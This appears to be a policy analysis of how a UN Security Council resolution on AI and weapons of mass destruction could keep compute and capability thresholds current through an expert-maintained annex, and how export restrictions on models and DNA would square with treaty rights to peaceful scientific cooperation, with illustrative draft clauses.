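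States first used this procedure to change the schedules after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions that October, and Russia made its own proposal and then objected to theirs. After the two sides compromised, the conference adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. The delay did less harm than it might have because the convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it. The schedules only determine which chemicals get routine checks. An AI resolution should have the same backup, so that it covers a model known to help weapon-makers even while the list is out of date.

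In the European Union, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers in the original law. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to block the change, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission appears not to have used this power yet.

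California's SB 53 gives its officials less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies could tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders could check this. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and the governor can veto its bill. A bill passed in response to the first recommendations would normally take effect in January 2028.

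The last column of the table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall during each procedure, at the threefold and sixfold yearly rates.

| Rule | Who decides | Who can block a change | Time taken | Type of reference | Fall in the compute needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1718 lists | Committee of 15, by consensus | Any member | 18 days in 2006 | Static, with a power to amend | 5 to 8 per cent |
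| Resolution 2396 | ICAO's council, by two-thirds | A majority of ICAO's members | 38 months for a new standard | Dynamic | 33- to 300-fold |
| Chemical weapons schedules | All parties, by silence or in conference | Any party, until the conference decides | 20 months in 2018–20 | The treaty's own list, and changes bind all parties | 6- to 19-fold |
| AI Act threshold | European Commission | Parliament or the governments | 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | The law's own figure, which officials can change | 1.3- to 2.4-fold |
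| SB 53 definitions | Legislature | Governor, unless overridden | About a year from the report | The law's own definitions, fixed until a new law | 3- to 6-fold |

National law adds a further delay if a state has copied the figure into a statute, because its parliament must then amend the statute whenever the figure changes. A resolution could require states to let a minister make the change by regulation, as the British government can already do for many Council decisions.

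### Borrowing the developers' own levels

A capability threshold doesn't age the same way, because it concerns what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. A drafter could refer to the capability thresholds that AI companies already use to decide which safeguards a model needs. However, Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons, as its June 2026 system card describes them, differ in several ways from those in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

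| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to create known biological or chemical threats |
| Higher level | A well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few leading specialists it needs for a new kind of weapon | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human |

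A model that could direct laboratory robots to produce a known, regulated pathogen without human help would reach OpenAI's higher level, but perhaps not Anthropic's, because the pathogen isn't new. If the resolution referred to "the developer's own threshold", the two companies could have different duties for the same ability.

Both sets of levels also leave out conduct that Resolution 1540 covers. Anthropic's lower level requires catastrophic damage, and OpenAI's framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so neither clearly includes help with a poison that could kill ten people. Neither set covers nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework leaves them for further research and sets no threshold.

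OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools people had in 2021. A fixed baseline year is worth copying because it shows the total help added since then, not just what each new model adds. But after ten years, few people will remember exactly what a student could find online in 2021, so the annex would have to describe the comparison group in some detail.

The companies' experience also suggests that the legal duty should begin when tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed the level. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its lower level as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos 5. If the duty began only when a developer "determines" that a model has crossed the level, it might not have applied to either model.

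Measuring capability levels takes too much work to be the only test of coverage. The novice trial in Boston took eight weeks and was still inconclusive, and no government could require such a trial for every model. The resolution can instead use training compute to determine who must test, and then use the capability level to determine what happens afterwards.

### Who would certify that a model has crossed

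At present the developer decides whether its model is dangerous, with whatever outside advice it chooses to take. The developer knows the model best, but it has a reason to interpret doubtful results as safe, because a finding that the model is dangerous can delay a profitable release.

A national authority has no such interest, though it may want its own country's companies to succeed. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the United States and China would probably need dedicated technical staff to run their incident channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The same staff could certify models. Beijing might prefer this to foreign inspectors. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing,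 and has not proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside companies.

Two authorities could still test the same model and disagree. If the weights are closed, the developer's home state should make the final decision, because it can order changes later. Open weights are a harder case, since a mistaken clearance cannot be reversed and affects every country. The home authority should at least have to consider another state's test results and answer them in writing before the developer publishes the weights. Governments might misuse this requirement to delay foreign rivals, so the deadline for answering should be short, perhaps 30 days.

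### Response levels instead of a fixed line

A Chinese proposal relies less on a single threshold. Liu Chong directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In late September, just after the Trump–Xi summit, he argued that AI is developing too quickly to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. He wanted a system in which the response changes with the risk, rather than abstract red lines.

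Liu's immediate aim was a shared vocabulary that would let the two governments agree on how much autonomy makes a system dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when rising risk should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. He thought mutual understanding should come before comprehensive rules, so he was not proposing a binding resolution.

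His idea would still work in an annex, which could have three levels. At the lowest, a developer would send its test results to the national authority. At the next, it would also have to safeguard the model against misuse and protect its weights. At the highest, it could not publish the weights. A mistake about the level would do less harm than a mistake about a single line between no duties and all of them, and states might find it easier to agree on the lower levels.

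But three levels need more boundaries than one threshold, and every boundary needs a definition and a test. "Adjust the response to the risk" would be as vague as "appropriate effective" if each government decided for itself how to adjust. The official talks haven't supplied the missing detail. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), China's record of the Trump–Xi meeting in November is short and adds little to Trump's phrase "joint guardrails".

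### Who should keep the annex

Standards bodies have experience writing technical texts that many countries use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has produced the standard for screening synthetic DNA, and its national members vote on drafts. But a new ISO standard commonly takes about three years, which is far too long for a compute threshold, and companies supply many of the experts. ISO would be better suited to matters that change slowly, such as how to run a screening test or protect a data centre.

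Government AI security institutes, such as Britain's, could supply the best evidence for an annex because they can test models themselves and handle secret information about weapons. But few countries have such an institute, and each institute answers to its own government, so most UN members would see a list written by the institutes as the work of a few rich states.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a better claim to speak for everyone. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. However, the Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters and asked it for policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" reports. Setting a legal threshold is prescriptive, and states could argue about whether terrorist weapons are military. The United States also voted against the appointments in February 2026. The panel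 could publish evidence for others to use, but it would need a new mandate to maintain the annex.

A Security Council committee has legal authority that the other bodies lack, because states have already agreed to accept the Council's decisions. But it has little scientific expertise, and the 1540 Committee has struggled to agree even on its own programme of work. It makes sense for a small independent expert group to recommend changes, using results from the institutes and the panel, and for the committee to have a limited time to block them.

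### Delegation, company influence and the veto

States that worried about the Council legislating in 2004 would worry more about a group of experts doing it. Under a dynamic reference, a government could acquire duties that it never negotiated, written by people it didn't choose. This objection is strongest against a body with closed membership. If the Council had dynamically adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, a few dozen exporting countries could have changed the law for every other state. The static references of 2006 avoided this problem but became outdated.

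A compromise is to limit what the experts may change. The chemical weapons procedure applies only to technical and administrative matters, and an AI resolution could similarly let the group change numbers and lists but not add duties. Large changes could still require a Council vote. No one should face prison because of an amendment that their own country hasn't published. The criminal offence illustrated earlier avoids that problem because it covers any model and doesn't depend on the annex.

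Company influence is a second complaint, and it is fair. Developers know the most about their models, so their thresholds are the obvious starting point. But either company can rewrite its own levels at any time. With a dynamic reference, doing so would also change the law for its competitors, perhaps by setting a level that its closed models could meet more easily than other companies' open ones. CNA reports that in September the state newspaper China Daily compared coordination among the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to a club that had written its rules before announcing its guests. Drafters can copy a company's wording once, fill its gaps and have the Council adopt it as its own text. Members of the expert group should have no financial interest in any developer.

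The veto is the hardest problem. A committee that works by consensus gives a veto to all fifteen members, not just the permanent five, so one government could protect a national company by blocking every update. The Council can avoid this by having updates take effect unless the committee agrees to reject them. The Al-Qaida sanctions list has had a similar rule since 2011. If an independent ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it. A member can refer the case to the Council, but the Council must then vote to keep the name, so a permanent member's veto would help remove it.

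Reversed defaults can also cause disputes. Under a 2015 resolution, the old sanctions on Iran, including those in Resolution 1737, would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the Council did not agree to keep the sanctions lifted before the 30-day deadline in late September. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so governments now disagree about which sanctions are in force. A similar dispute over an AI annex would leave companies with two different limits.

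The permanent members may also refuse to apply to their largest companies a procedure they accepted for people on a sanctions list. If so, the fallback is a static annex that the committee reviews every year by consensus, with the rule on models known to be dangerous as a backup. The annex would go out of date, but a resolution with it would still cover more than one without it.

The illustration below comes from no existing draft and uses the stronger version. An unopposed change would take 60 days to pass and up to 120 more to reach national law, about half a year in all. At the three- and sixfold rates, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in that time. If the experts lowered the figure in step with these falls, the tenfold cap would force a Council vote after about 2.1 years at the threefold rate and about 1.3 years at the sixfold rate:

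> *Decides* that an annex to this resolution shall set the training-compute figure and the capability levels for covered models, and the minimum length and list of sequences for synthesis screening; *decides* that a group of independent experts, whom the Secretary-General shall appoint from all regions and who shall have no financial interest in any developer or supplier, shall review the annex every six months and may recommend technical changes to it, but no new duties; *decides* that each recommended change shall take effect 60 days after the group publishes it with reasons, unless within that time the Committee rejects it by consensus or a member refers it to the Council, and that a change so referred shall take effect after a further 60 days unless the Council decides to reject it; *decides* that any change that would move the training-compute figure more than tenfold from the last figure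 approved by the Council shall require a decision of the Council; and *decides* that all States shall give effect to each change in national law within 120 days, and shall not punish anyone under a change for conduct that took place before they did so;

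## Treaty rights to peaceful scientific cooperation

Each time the experts lower a threshold in the annex, officials will have to decide more requests from scientists abroad for copies of models. Suppose a public laboratory in Accra asks a French university for the weights of a model that predicts which mutations would let the dengue virus escape a vaccine. The laboratory wants to learn how long a vaccine will keep working in Ghana. French officials refuse because the predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, and because they doubt the laboratory could protect the weights from theft. Ghana's government could reply that both countries have joined treaties that promise scientific exchange for peaceful purposes.

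### The three articles

Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties "have the right to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and they undertake to facilitate that exchange. UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance* also quotes a duty for parties "in a position to do so" to help develop biology for preventing disease and for other peaceful purposes.

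The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed terms, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI*. Parties have a similar right to exchange chemicals, equipment and information about chemistry. They must not maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede peaceful trade or research. They must also review their chemical trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's purpose. These terms most help a state that objects to export controls, though "incompatible" leaves room for controls that serve the convention. The rights are also "subject to the provisions of this Convention", so they don't extend to weapons.

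Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*) protects an "inalienable right" to study, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Under those two articles, nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on the weapons or help other states get them, and the other parties promise not to make or acquire them. A separate paragraph of Article IV gives the right to the fullest possible exchange, but does not call it "inalienable". Under Article III, a party may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material is subject to IAEA safeguards, which include inspections.

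None of the three articles entitles a state to a particular item. "Fullest possible" leaves a lot to the supplier's judgement. A company that turns down a foreign customer for commercial reasons probably doesn't put its government in breach. The rights belong to states, so the laboratory in Accra would need Ghana's government to take up its case.

The dengue model probably counts as scientific information for the peaceful use of a biological agent, although the negotiators were not thinking of AI models. The case for a general-purpose model is weaker, because it can explain tax law as well as virology. A state that claimed the model's weights under Article X would be claiming a right to almost any software that biologists find useful.

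### Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540

Without a savings clause, an AI resolution could override treaty promises of peaceful scientific cooperation, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts duties to the Security Council above other treaty duties. France could rely on Article 103 if the resolution required it to refuse cooperation, but probably not if the resolution only allowed it to refuse, since a permission is not a duty.

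In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council gave up this priority for the three treaties. Paragraph 5 provides that none of the resolution's obligations "shall be interpreted so as to conflict with or alter" the rights and obligations of the treaties' parties. It also preserves the responsibilities of the IAEA and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the chemical treaty. A government must therefore interpret its duty to control exports under paragraph 3 consistently with Article X.

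Paragraph 5 doesn't settle what the treaty rights are. A supplier and a buyer who disagree about Article X can both cite the paragraph, and it names nobody to decide between them. It protects only parties to the three treaties, so it gives India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no protection on nuclear energy. It doesn't mention trade agreements. It limits only the resolution's own obligations, so it would not apply if France chose stricter controls than the resolution required.

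The preamble of Resolution 1540 also states that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation and that peaceful goals should not serve as a cover for proliferation, but a preamble creates no duty. The Council left the same tension unresolved in Resolution 1887 (2009). Paragraph 12 underlines the right in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and paragraph 13 calls for stricter national controls on exports of sensitive nuclear fuel technology.

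### The dispute over export controls

Governments have argued about these rights for decades, and much of the argument concerns the Australia Group. Its 42 member states require licences for the items on its lists even when the buyer's country has joined both conventions. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly developing countries, object that the group discriminates between parties to the same treaty. About 150 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have no say in the group's lists. In 1992 the group's members committed to reviewing their controls, aiming to remove them for parties that fully complied with the new chemical convention. They kept the controls, and critics regard this as a broken promise.

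In the 1990s, negotiators began work on a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Pearson's *Article X*, their mandate included specific measures for "effective and full implementation of Article X". The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, and the protocol was never finished. Some longtime critics of export control groups have since found it more useful to join them. India, for example, joined the Australia Group in 2018.

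China took the dispute to the General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution on peaceful uses. Huang, in the South China Morning Post, described it as the first arms control resolution Beijing had proposed there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Algeria. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 61 Texts* reports that Switzerland voted against it because it thought two paragraphs wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control groups. Brazil abstained because the sponsors had not included other delegations' proposals to balance the text. Viet Nam supported it as recognition of a right to technology transfer.

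The full Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second version in 2022 and a third in 2024. The third passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. Support for China's resolution had grown by 27 votes in three years, while the number of opponents had not changed. Since abstentions fell by only eight, much of the gain must have come from countries that had not voted in 2021.

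In the 2024 text, the UN General Assembly noted "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" with concern and wanted export control groups to be transparent and inclusive. It urged states, in wording close to Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, but added that this was "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". It also recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange. This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where "inalienable" describes a different right and only parties benefit. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so the new wording doesn't enlarge the treaty rights, though Ghana's diplomats could quote it.

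The Assembly adopted a fourth version of the resolution in late 2026. According to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the resolution to AI, saying that AI was developing rapidly while the technology gap between rich and poor countries widened. He criticised the abuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". He claimed that a large majority had voted for the resolution but gave no count.

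The Security Council had split over the same subject in August 2025, when it discussed the 1540 Committee. China's delegate called for a non-discriminatory export control order and an end to restrictions on peaceful uses by developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. Pakistan's delegate warned that export control groups "must avoid cartelization" and proposed a working group, open to all states, on access to technology and cases of denial. The American delegate accused China of blocking the Committee's 2025 programme of work with a false account of how export controls affect trade. China denied the accusation.

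Algeria's delegate cited AI as one reason the threat from non-State actors had grown, and asked for a balance between preventing misuse and allowing peaceful use. Russia's delegate opposed bringing subjects such as digital development and information security into the Committee's work, an objection that would probably extend to AI. An AI resolution that gave the Committee new tasks would therefore face two existing disputes, over export controls and the Committee's mandate.

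### The suppliers' answer

Suppliers reply that the same treaties require them to check their exports. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bars parties from transferring the banned agents, toxins and weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and from helping any state, group of states or international organisation acquire them. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars parties from helping "anyone" do what the convention bans. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. A government can hardly meet these obligations without finding out who a buyer is and what the buyer wants, usually through licensing. The OPCW calls enforcing the chemical ban while promoting trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

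This is a good defence of licensing, but it doesn't justify every refusal. The treaties don't require 42 governments to write the lists among themselves, or French officials to treat a laboratory in Accra worse than an equally secure one in Rome.

The answer also fits AI and terrorism less well than it fits the older disputes. The nuclear treaty's promise not to help binds only five states and covers only help to other states. Article III of the biological treaty doesn't mention help to private persons, and a model that predicts mutations is not itself a banned agent or weapon. Only the chemical treaty, which bans helping "anyone", clearly covers a terrorist who asks a model for help. If France wanted to justify refusing the dengue model because terrorists might steal it, it would do better to rely on Resolution 1540 or a new resolution than on Article III.

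The nuclear rule on safeguards is a more useful precedent. It lets a supplier sell on condition that inspectors check the material, instead of either refusing the sale or selling without restrictions. French officials could similarly approve the transfer to Accra if the laboratory met a security standard and allowed occasional inspections.

### Which AI duties would restrict transfers

Most of the duties proposed for an AI resolution concern what happens inside a state. They would affect the treaty rights only where they stop something from reaching another country.

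| Duty | Would it restrict transfers between states? | Strength of a treaty objection |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Only supply to someone who wants a weapon | None, since the treaties protect peaceful uses |
| Developer safeguards | Sometimes, when a developer withholds a model or blocks users abroad | Weak, if users at home face the same limits |
| Protection of weights against theft | No | None |
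| Licences to send weights abroad | Yes | Strong for biological and chemical tools, weaker for general-purpose models |
| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | Yes, because scientists abroad can't download them either | Moderate |
| Synthesis screening | Yes, when a supplier refuses a foreign order or a buyer must avoid foreign suppliers that don't screen | Moderate |
| Access rules for new experimental data | Yes, when a scientist abroad can't get verified | Strong, if verification favours well-known institutions |
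| Incident reporting | No | None |

A licensing duty is easier to defend if it depends on the risk of misuse rather than the buyer's country. The abandoned American rule on model weights exempted open weights but presumed denial for companies based outside a short list of partner countries, which is the kind of treatment non-aligned states complain about. The illustrative paragraph on weights would instead require refusal only where officials had reasonable grounds to believe that a non-State actor would use the weights for a weapon. Ghana, for example, could still object to how France applied the test, but it could not object that the resolution itself disfavoured Ghana.

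China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, according to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*. He warned against a "petty us-vs-them clique in the tech sector" and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", and called on countries to promote open-source models. As reported, he didn't claim that any treaty gives states a right to open models. But a laboratory like the one in Accra needs no licence for a published model, so a ban on publication would remove its easiest source.

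China has a commercial interest here because its companies publish many of the leading open models. But its own Assembly resolution leaves non-proliferation obligations intact, so a ban limited to models that fail a serious weapons test would be consistent with it. A ban on all large open models would be hard to reconcile with Fu's remarks.

The rule on DNA buyers could also harm developing countries in a way that Article X was meant to prevent. If laboratories everywhere must buy only from suppliers that screen, a small company in West Africa without screening software would lose its customers abroad. The later start date proposed for buyers would help such companies only if someone also helped them install the software.

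### Remedies for the laboratory in Accra

The simplest remedy is to copy paragraph 5 into the new resolution. France could then no longer claim that the Council had overridden Article X, and would have to argue that its refusal was consistent with the treaty. This would help Ghana's lawyers but would not get the laboratory a model. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a party to complain to the Security Council about a breach, but France has a veto there. A bare savings clause could also weaken the resolution, because a government that didn't want to restrict its own developers could claim that Article X prohibited such restrictions.

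A test of necessity and non-discrimination would give the clause more content. French officials would have to consider whether safeguards short of refusal, such as better locks and a separate computer without an internet connection, would reduce the danger enough. They would also have to treat the laboratory as they would a similar one in Italy. If they had to give written reasons, the laboratory could correct a mistake about its security or fix a weakness and apply again. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has long included a comparable test. It allows a government to restrict trade where necessary to protect health, but not in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries.

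World Trade Organization panels can rule on that trade test, but the AI resolution would have no equivalent body. The 1540 Committee decides by consensus, so a supplier with a seat on it could block any finding against itself. Pakistan's proposed working group might hear such cases, but suppliers would fear pressure to reveal intelligence about a buyer. Without a body to rule on it, the test would mainly force officials to explain their refusals. That would still be useful, because a laboratory refused without reasons cannot tell whether the problem is its security or its nationality.

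Under a paired duty, a state that refused to provide a copy would have to offer an alternative. France might run the model on a secure server and let the laboratory submit dengue sequences, or have a French institute make the predictions for it. For a question about one vaccine, either would probably be as good as having the weights. Staff could also watch for requests unrelated to dengue. Of the three remedies, only the paired duty would give the laboratory an answer to its scientific question.

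Such a promise can be weak, as in paragraph 7 of Resolution 1540, which only "invites" states to offer help. In August 2025 the Committee's chair told the Council of 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. A binding duty would meet more resistance. Governments would have to pay for the servers, because a university that built a model on a research grant can't run a service for the world. Suppliers would also want to refuse access altogether where even supervised answers could help a weapon-maker.

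Some buyers would also object, because supervised use would leave them dependent on a foreign host. It would not give Ghana the free choice of technology that China's ambassador described. The duty should therefore include help for laboratories that want to qualify for their own copy. Supervised use is partly compatible with the American position. Michael Kratsios told the Council that Washington wanted allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology", and supervised access would let American companies keep their weights. He would presumably still object to a binding duty to provide supervised access.

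A combination would work best. Many states would expect at least the protection they got in 2004, so the savings clause should stay. The test would limit how states use their discretion, and a modest duty on access would make a refusal less costly for science. The combination below is an illustration and comes from no existing draft:

> *Decides* that this resolution leaves unchanged what parties may do and must do under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that States shall interpret it accordingly; *decides* that any State which, in carrying out this resolution, refuses or restricts a transfer of a covered model, synthetic DNA or RNA, or experimental data to a recipient in another State shall: (a) do so only where no less restrictive measure would adequately reduce the risk that a non-State actor would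 make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and apply the same criteria whatever the recipient's nationality; (b) give the recipient's Government written reasons within 30 days of the request, or within three days for work on an outbreak, omitting only what would endanger security or an investigation; and (c) where the recipient is a recognized institution with a peaceful purpose, arrange supervised use of the model or data, or an equivalent service, unless that would itself create such a risk; and *decides* that States in a position to do so shall help such institutions and small suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, on request, to meet the security and screening requirements of this resolution;
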